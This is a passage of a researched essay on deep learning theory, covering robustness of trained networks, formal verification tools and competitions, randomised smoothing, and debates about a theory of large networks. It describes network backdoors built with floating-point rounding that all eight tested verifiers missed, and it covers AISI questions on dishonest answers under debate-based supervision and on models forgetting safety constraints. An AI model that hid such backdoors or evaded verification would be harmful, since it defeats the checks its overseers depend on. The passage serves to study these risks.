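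The activation function also changes what the units learn. If the initial weights are very small, each unit's weights first change direction and only then grow. With $p=1$, every training example that switches a unit on has equal influence on its direction, so the unit turns towards the average of its class. With $p=3$, the examples closest to the unit's current direction have the most influence, so it tends to turn towards a single cluster.

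Min and Vidal proved part of this for a training set containing only the cluster centres. They conjectured that training reaches the robust classifier, and this held in experiments with ten clusters. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit Min and Vidal with a proof for gradient flow.

Larger values of $p$ also helped beyond clustered data. On MNIST digits sorted into odd and even, they made a two-layer network more robust and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. However, the units did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

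### How long training takes to become robust

Even when gradient flow leads to a robust network, ordinary gradient descent may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed perhaps the smallest possible case. There are two training examples, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, and the network is

$$f(x)=\max(0,\;w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\;w_2x+b_2)$$

The most robust boundary is at zero, halfway between the examples, and training does converge to it. But late in training the boundary is at

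$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps $t$, so $x^*$ shrinks as $1/\ln t$. Halving the distance to the best boundary therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but they haven't proved this. The slow convergence is also a reason for caution about the negative theorems, which describe the weights that unlimited training would produce. A real network may stop training far from that limit.

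### Stable and unstable networks with the same architecture

For many data distributions, architecture alone can't guarantee that a network is robust. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. An earlier paper had shown that an accurate but unstable network can exist alongside a stable one, possibly with a different architecture. In their theorem, both networks have the same architecture and make no errors on the training or test data, and their weights can be arbitrarily close.

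Suppose a network answers "yes" inside a cube and "no" outside it, and about half of the data lie on the cube's corners, exactly on the boundary. The answers there are correct, but a small random change keeps a corner point inside the cube only if all $d$ of its coordinates move inwards, which has a probability of $1/2^d$. A second network with a slightly larger cube is correct on the same data and withstands these changes. The loss on unaltered data is zero for both networks, so as a training objective it favours neither. Penalising large weights doesn't reliably help, because scaling down the weights before the final yes-or-no step doesn't move the boundary.

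This is not a good model of how image classifiers fail, though. In the theorem, almost any tiny random change alters the classification of a corner point, while the networks that Sutton and colleagues tested withstood random changes several times larger than the ones deliberately chosen to fool them. Real images seem to lie slightly away from the boundary, not on it. The theorem shows that low error and a given architecture don't guarantee robustness, but not which of the two networks gradient descent would find.

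### From two layers to a ResNet

None of the theorems about gradient training covers a ResNet. The result about small weights requires the whole output to scale with the weights, but a residual block outputs $x+F(x)$. If $F$ has two layers without biases, doubling its weights multiplies $F(x)$ by four and leaves $x$ unchanged. Frei and colleagues mention an extension to a broader family of networks, but it concerns which weights training tends to produce, not whether those weights make the network robust.

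The later steps of the proofs are harder to extend because they rely on writing each hidden unit's weights as a sum of training inputs. This works because the hidden layer receives the inputs directly. In a deeper network, the later layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which change throughout training. Frei and colleagues describe other architectures and other kinds of data as a challenging open question, and the 2026 analysis by Smorodinsky and colleagues still required a network with only two hidden units.

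Practical training also differs in other ways. Engineers use small batches, weight decay and often Adam, and they stop after a limited number of steps. To make a network robust, they usually train it on altered images, as Schmidt and colleagues did, and this replaces the loss that the theorems assume. Min and Vidal's new units again improved robustness in one experiment with a 152-layer ResNet, but the ResNet was already trained and only supplied the inputs to a two-layer network. The experiment therefore didn't test the new units inside a deep network.

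The two-layer theorems also give the same limit on robustness for all initial weights. Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets that differed only in their random seeds, and the share of images with certified robustness varied greatly between them. The theorems allow such variation below a common limit but don't predict it, and a theory of robustness for ResNets would have to account for it.

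## Proving that a finished network is robust

Formal verification takes the weights of a finished network as given and uses a program to try to prove that the network is robust. This sometimes succeeds, even though nobody can predict how robust a ResNet will be from its training alone.

Suppose a network correctly assigns the input $x_0$ to class $c$. To show that no change of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel alters the answer, a verifier has to prove for every other class $i$ that

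$$f_c(x)-f_i(x)>0\quad\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_c$ and $f_i$ are the network's scores for the two classes, and $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The allowed inputs form a box around $x_0$, and any input in the box with a negative score difference is a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of this kind. Many verifiers can also answer "unknown".

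### Why exact checking is slow

Most verification methods assume that the network's non-linear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0,z)$. A unit outputs $z$ if its input $z$ is positive everywhere in the box, and zero if $z$ is negative everywhere. If every unit fit one of these two cases, the whole network would be linear inside the box, and a computer could find the smallest value of $f_c-f_i$ almost immediately.

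The difficulty comes from undecided units, whose input is positive in some parts of the box and negative in others. An exact check can treat every combination of undecided units being on or off as a separate case, and the network is linear in each one. But $k$ undecided units give up to $2^k$ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and $10^{30}$ for 100. Some cases can't occur, but usually far too many remain to check.

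In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved it quickly for every network would therefore also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of these is a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where every variable is either true (1) or false (0). Suppose one of the puzzle's conditions is that $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true. The unit

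$$\max(0,\;x_2-x_1-x_3)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also needs a term $x_j-\max(0,\,2x_j-1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the network's output is the sum of all these terms, it reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a proof that the output is always positive is a proof that the puzzle has no solution.

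NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, though, and others may be much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven competing verifiers solved all 100 puzzles of this type, which had up to 100 variables.

### Intervals, lines and branches

A quicker approach is to calculate limits on the output without considering every case. Interval propagation does this by recording only the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. It is fast and sound, but it can be very imprecise. Take a network with two identical units:

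$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x),\qquad 0\le x\le1$$

The true output is always 0. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, and interval propagation ignores that both units depend on the same $x$, so it can only bound their difference between $-1$ and $1$. This is known as the dependency problem, and in a deep network such errors can build up across layers. Mirman, Baader and Vechev have proved more general limits on what interval propagation can verify. Computing the exact range isn't practical in general, because a method that could do so could also solve the logic puzzles.

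Linear relaxation keeps more information by limiting each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, both units equal $x$ throughout the range, so the difference is $x-x=0$ and the result is exact. For an undecided unit whose input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the lines are

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Suppose $x$ in the example ranges from $-1$ to 1 instead, so that both units are undecided. The upper line for the first unit is $(x+1)/2$ and the lower line for the second is $\alpha x$, so the output is at most

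$$\frac{x+1}{2}-\alpha x$$

If $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, this can be as large as 1, which is no better than interval propagation. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, it is 1/2 for every $x$. The choice of slope therefore matters, and a verifier can improve its slopes by gradient ascent.

The verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. When $x$ is at most 0, both units output 0, and when $x$ is at least 0, both output $x$, so their difference is exactly 0 in both cases. A branch-and-bound verifier splits a case only if the limits are too loose to settle it, so it often needs far fewer than $2^k$ cases.

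The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. The α part adjusts the slopes, and the β part includes the splits when calculating the limits. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on this approach, which runs efficiently on graphics processors.

### What verifiers can handle

Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. In 2025, α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. It found proofs for 1,493 of them and counterexamples for 1,082.

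This percentage is a poor guide to what verifiers can do with large networks, because 40% of the questions concerned two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the other benchmarks, including two from a second track, give a better idea:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
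| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a misleading measure of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it, but some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 pixel values. A benchmark of image generators included networks with up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs could vary.

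The ResNet and transformer results don't measure how robust these networks are, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmarks, left out the images that a basic version of the method could already verify. For the transformers, it also left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

The transformers were very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and the designers had replaced the usual type of normalisation with one that is easier to verify. They classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proofs allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. Even so, more than a third of the questions remained unsolved. Language models have billions of weights, so exact verification is far from practical for them.

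The next competition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 questions about 467 networks in the main track, which now included the same transformers and VGG-16. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Verifiers may therefore improve more quickly, but faster verifiers won't remove the worst-case difficulty.

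Verifiers can also contain bugs. One of the 2025 benchmarks had 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any proof reported for them had to be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed this benchmark too. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that competitions should eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

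### Averaging over random noise

The methods above follow a network's computation layer by layer, so they get harder to use as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier $g$ from the network $h$. To classify an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the answer that $h$ gives most often.

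Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If $h$ gives the same answer on a share $p>1/2$ of all noisy copies of $x_0$, then $g$ gives that answer on every input within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

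The noisy copies form a cloud around $x_0$, with 99% of the cloud on the correct side of a boundary. Moving the input moves the whole cloud, and $g$ changes its answer only when half of the cloud has crossed. The boundary that requires the least movement is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. Since 1% of the cloud is already across, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the centre has to move by $2.33\times0.5=1.16$ to reach it.

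Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from a sample. If $h$ gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies, then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty. To double the radius with the same amount of noise, $h$ would have to give the same answer on about 16 million copies. Using more noise takes less computation, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so engineers usually train $h$ on noisy images.

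The main advantage is that the calculation uses only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any architecture and size. With a ResNet-50, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of the ImageNet images they tested, at a radius of 0.5. But the certificate covers only $g$, and $h$ may still be fragile. The guarantee also requires running the network on many noisy copies of each image, instead of once.

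The radius is also hard to compare with a limit on each pixel. If an attacker spread a change of length 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each value would change by only 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. But the same certificate also covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

### Choosing what to prove

Both kinds of certificate cover only the inputs around one chosen image. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues encountered this limitation in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), when they tried to verify a small robot car that used a camera to follow a track made of Lego road plates. They collected 385 images and trained a network with about 234,000 weights to find the centre of the track in each image.

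Ideally, they would have proved that the network finds the centre of the track in every possible image of a track. But there is no formula for that set of images, so they chose the usual local property instead:

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\|N(x)-N(x_0)\|_\infty\le\delta$$

The property requires that small changes to one of the collected images move the predicted centre by at most $\delta$. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that the property gives no real guarantee for unseen data.

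None of the six verifiers that Bukhari and colleagues used could prove even the local property. One wasn't suitable for networks that output coordinates instead of classes, three stopped with errors and one returned "unknown". The sixth calculated limits on the output, but when every pixel value could change by 0.001 (on a normalised scale), it could only place the centre of the track somewhere between columns 9 and 107 of a 112-pixel-wide image. With changes of 0.01, the limits covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the wide limits to the network's sensitivity, but the verification method could also be a cause.

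Useful properties are easier to state for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers have written ten properties that cover whole ranges of these numbers. This approach is closer to how people verify ordinary software, but it doesn't work for networks whose inputs are pixels.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes to images and text, with mixed results:

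- One benchmark in the competition used a second network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 questions, but the proofs are only as meaningful as the generator.
- Another used a detailed 3D model of a room to work out how an image changes when the camera moves. Some of the movements were only a hundredth of a millimetre.
- For the sentence classifiers, researchers collected rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and another rewording may fall outside it.

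Local proofs can still support a guarantee about new data if the images are a random sample from the task distribution $D$. An engineer can run a verifier on $m$ fresh images and count an image as a failure if the network misclassifies it or the verifier can't prove the property. The true robust error $L_D^{\epsilon}$ is then at most the share of failures plus the same margin as for an ordinary held-out test, with the same confidence. But at 100 seconds per image, the proofs for 10,000 images could take 12 days.

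This partly answers Bukhari and colleagues' concern, but the guarantee is only an average. Someone still has to run the verifier on a particular new photograph to find out whether the network is robust on it.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, so the order of a calculation can matter:

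$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad(2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

The order in which a computer adds up a unit's inputs depends on its hardware, its software and how many images it processes at once. On some systems, the order can also vary at random from run to run.

Szász and colleagues showed that floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof completely. They added a unit to a small MNIST network that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result determines whether the network gives correct or incorrect answers. Its accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers they tested missed this backdoor.

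They also built networks whose output depends on the order in which numbers are added. Using PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten. All the verifiers detected the problem in this network, because their bounds happened to include the harmful value. All the verifiers missed a harder version, though none of the eight computing set-ups in the experiment triggered it.

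Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such backdoors, so they matter mainly if the network's supplier might be malicious. But rounding also causes disagreements about ordinary networks when an input is very close to the boundary between two answers. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. The verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 questions about the CIFAR-100 ResNets. The organisers counted 19 of these proofs as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples.

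For 2026, the organisers decided that only a counterexample that works without any tolerance can override another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the program that checks counterexamples also rounds its results.

One solution is to verify the exact program that people will run. Szász and colleagues proved that interval propagation is sound for a program that always adds numbers in the same order, if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. For programs whose order varies, the verifier would have to find the worst possible order, which they suspect is NP-hard. They don't offer a practical verifier for that case.

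### How architecture and training affect verification

How engineers design and train a network affects whether a verifier succeeds, even though the verifier works only on the finished network. For example, Bukhari and colleagues found that the max-pooling layers (which keep only the largest value in each small patch) and the final tanh function in their network were too complicated for many tools.

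Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU unit always lies between 2 and 4. The unit is always switched on and outputs $z$, so it causes no difficulty. But we could replace it with

$$\max(0,\,z-3)-\max(0,\,3-z)+3$$

which also equals $z$. The network now has two undecided units where it had none. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter uses this idea to make networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of its questions, but the next best tool solved only 35%. So how easily a verifier can prove a property depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute.

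Training can also make verification easier. One method runs interval propagation at every training step and minimises the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow and leave few units undecided. The CIFAR-100 ResNets in the competition were trained with a basic version of CROWN, and one of the two transformers had a small interval-based term in its loss. Verifiers would therefore probably do worse than the table shows on networks of the same size with ordinary training.

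Bukhari and colleagues tried something similar by adding the robustness requirement to the loss. In tests, the resulting network satisfied the requirement much more often than the original did, but the verifier's bounds on its output were no tighter, so the network was no easier to verify.

No theory predicts how many robustness proofs a given combination of data, architecture and training method will allow. Even the random seed can change that number a great deal, as it did for Le and Cao's MNIST networks. An engineer who needs proofs could therefore train several networks, keep the one with the most proofs on one set of images, and measure its robustness on another set.

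## Whether a theory of large networks is possible

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about whether it will lead to a theory of large networks. Part of the disagreement is about what such a theory would have to do. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and some researchers would be content with a similar theory of networks. Others want guarantees about what a particular network will do on untested inputs.

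### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues published the most detailed optimistic case in April 2026 and revised it in November. They call the theory learning mechanics and expect it to resemble a branch of physics. Just as forces move objects through space, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible weights. The theory should start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. It would predict average behaviour and other coarse quantities instead of proving worst-case bounds. They expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks.

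Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite-size limits, measured laws such as scaling laws, and rules for setting hyperparameters. They also cite universality, the tendency of different networks to end up alike. Convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when trained with matched computing power, data and training recipes. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If different networks reach similar solutions, the explanation should depend only on what they share, and may be simpler than a full account of any one of them.

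Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar two representations look depends on the measure used. Networks can also be alike in one respect but not another. Le and Cao's networks, for example, had similar accuracy but differed in certified robustness, so a theory built on universality might predict a network's accuracy without predicting its certified robustness.

Simon and colleagues also reply to common doubts. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers now have far more phenomena to measure and more colleagues from other sciences, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Another doubt is that solvable models are much too simple to explain language models. They agree that a full theory will take a long time, but think theories of individual parts can be useful before then.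 Their examples include hyperparameter transfer, some new optimisers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output to particular training examples.

They list ten open problems that they expect the theory to be able to solve within a decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, so their forecast is at least partly testable.

### How useful the present work is

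*Quick Paper Review* (LawrenceC, 2026), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. LawrenceC argues that theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain known phenomena, and that people could have found the main exception, the μP method of transferring settings between models, by experiment or from a simple toy model. Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that nearly all of μP's benefit came from one layer's learning rate gives this objection some support, since engineers could have found that rate by trial and error. Engineers also told LawrenceC that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models.

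LawrenceC also objected that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network. Simon and colleagues accept that identifying the algorithms inside trained networks is a task for mechanistic interpretability. They compare that field to biology and their own theory to physics.

In the comments on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob defended theory by comparing it to early twentieth-century physics. Suppose people then had needed to know whether the sun would destroy the earth. Physicists had an exact treatment of the hydrogen atom, some useful limits and measurements of light from the stars. None of these explained the sun by itself, but physicists who kept working on them eventually reached theories that did. He argued that critics who dismiss a theory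 because it explains only a small part of deep learning would have dismissed this work too.

LawrenceC replied that physicists of the 1930s were much further ahead than deep learning theorists are now. They knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from. Scaling laws resemble their charts of the brightness and temperature of stars, but deep learning theorists have only rudimentary ideas about how SGD produces capable networks. LawrenceC thought Lord Kelvin was a closer parallel. Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the evidence from biology. He didn't know about nuclear energy, and more calculation with the physics he had would not have corrected the figure. On this view, deep learning theory needs a new idea more than longer calculations.

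A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more about infinite-width limits, LawrenceC concluded that μP grew out of earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, rather than being one brilliant researcher's isolated achievement, and that this line of work had produced predictions that held up in practice. But LawrenceC still thought a theory of why SGD generalises, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn was "far from established".

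### The missing description of data

One commenter on the review thought that theorists had been studying the wrong thing. The commenter argued that the failure of such sophisticated theory to explain much about language models suggests that the complexity lies in the data. Writing Ruby code obviously has more in common with writing Python code than with designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions alone.

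LawrenceC answered that the 2016 random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must refer to the data, and that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another to succeed. Generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues likewise say that researchers need theories of both the structure in data and how networks learn it. Barkeshli and colleagues' results on random walks are evidence for this, because transformers learned the walks at a different rate from simple counting.

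Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, propose a specific property that the data might have. A function of $d$ variables is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a reasonable number of smaller functions (at most polynomial in $d$), each of which depends on only a few variables. For example, a function of eight variables might have the form

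$$f=g_7\Big(g_5\big(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\;g_6\big(g_3(x_5,x_6),\,g_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

To approximate this function to an accuracy of $\epsilon$, a network with one hidden layer may need about $\epsilon^{-8}$ weights, or 100 million for $\epsilon=0.1$. A deep network with the same tree structure only has to approximate seven functions of two variables. Each takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ weights, so the total for the same $\epsilon$ is 700, ignoring constants. Danhofer and colleagues think this is also why convolutional networks do well on images. They attribute the success to each filter covering only a small patch, not to the network applying the same filter everywhere.

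They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, because any such calculation breaks down into logic gates with few inputs. They therefore think the tasks people train networks on very probably have this property.

But a property this common can't explain much about generalisation. A table of random labels also has it if the table's length grows only polynomially with $d$, so the property doesn't distinguish the true labels from the random ones that networks memorised. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every compositionally sparse function from examples. The property implies that a suitable deep network exists, but not that SGD will find it.

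Learning becomes easier if the training data also contain the inputs and outputs of the smaller functions. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that text that spells out intermediate steps helps language models in a similar way. If so, a theory of data would have to cover which steps people write down as well as which functions they compute.

### Simple solutions and limited data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI safety depends on understanding how data shape a network's internal workings. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Developers mostly try to make language models behave well by choosing their training data, such as example answers or human ratings, without knowing what internal computation the training will produce.

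The paper relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. It assigns each solution a complexity $\lambda$, which is lower if the loss stays low over a larger region of weights around that solution. Suppose $u$ is a simple solution and $v$ is a more complex one with a lower loss $\ell$. After $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favours $u$, up to smaller terms, as long as

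$$(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\ln n\;>\;n\,(\ell_u-\ell_v)$$

If the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its complexity is 10 lower, it is preferred until there are about 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution could be a shortcut that only roughly matches what the developers intended. In that case, training could produce the wrong behaviour even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly.

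This result is about Bayesian inference, not SGD. Bayesian inference weighs all possible settings of the network's parameters. Commenters on LawrenceC's second post disagreed about how much the difference matters. One thought singular learning theory already explained why SGD generalises, because simple functions take up more of the parameter space. Others replied that the theory shows only that large models can generalise and that networks favour some functions over others, not that they favour the right ones. SGD did better than random guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments, which is another reason not to treat it as equivalent to Bayesian inference.

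The commenters also disputed whether the formula applies to networks with far more weights than examples, since it is most accurate when $n$ is large. A defender of the theory said such approximations often work for smaller $n$ too, and that only experiments can show when.

Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* is more combative. It argues that classical learning theory starts from the wrong assumptions and that a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory.

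Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer the objection that developers can keep AI safe by trial and error. They compare AI to steam engines, which engineers first built that way. Higher pressures and temperatures then led to fatal accidents, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. The comparison shows why a theory might become necessary, but not that researchers can develop one in time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves find it "quite plausible" that the level of understanding safety requires is out of reach.

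### The guarantees that safety researchers want

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published a research agenda that makes these requirements more concrete. AISI's *Learning Theory* includes questions about:

- how quickly a model can forget its safety constraints when developers continue to train it, and whether theorists can prove an upper limit;
- how much harm an adversary of a given strength could cause, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose;
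- whether theorists can prove guarantees for AI agents that could run on today's largest systems, instead of for idealised ones such as Solomonoff induction;
- whether training has come close enough to an equilibrium, since some proofs about methods of supervising AI hold only if it has.

Several of these concern worst cases. One proposed way to supervise AI systems, in which two models debate, comes with a proof that the answers are honest in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and a system answers 100 million questions a day, the proof still allows 100 dishonest answers a day. AISI wants to know whether developers can limit what a system can do in those cases. It warns in its agenda that average-case arguments offer little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare but unsafe states.

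Learning mechanics mainly describes averages, so even a successful version would leave much of this demand unmet. It could still help with another item on the agenda, forecasting during training when a model is likely to develop harmful tendencies, so that developers can intervene.

AISI also notes "a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models". For example, theorists don't know whether the noise from small batches helps training or is only a side effect of saving computation. They also don't know why normalisation layers work so well. AISI would accept either an explanation of such practices or reasonable assurance that leaving them out of a theory does no harm. The assurance may be easier to get. For the infinite-depth theories of ResNets, it would mean showing that adding normalisation layers doesn't change the conclusions.

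### When AI does the proving

Another objection to learning mechanics is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They also think that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. LawrenceC found this the weakest of their replies, largely out of doubt that the present work is useful.

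People now look less likely to remain involved in proving theorems than in deciding what to prove. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and in learning theory, GPT-6 Astra contributed to the theorem about infinite ResNets.

But a shortage of proofs is only part of the problem, because a theorem's assumptions must also hold for real data. Suppose an AI system proved that a ResNet trained with SGD has an error below 5% on any data with some property $P$. To apply the theorem to photographs, someone would still need evidence that photographs have $P$. AI could propose candidates for $P$ and test them on samples, but no formal proof can show that real photographs have the property, and a sample is weak evidence for a property that must hold even for very rare images. Faster proving would therefore help most where theorists already know the data distribution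 or can state a convincing assumption about it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have scaled back attempts to explain trained networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct benefits for safety. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had aimed to break networks down into components and fully explain how these work together, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

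Lindsey considers the change urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading it, and because developers increasingly need to investigate why models misbehave. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce.

These decisions are only indirect evidence about learning mechanics, because both teams study what networks have learned, not how training produces it. The decisions also reflect what the companies need soon, not only what they think is possible. But Simon and colleagues were counting on interpretability researchers to supply well-described mechanisms for theorists to explain, and the teams with the best access to the largest models may now supply fewer.
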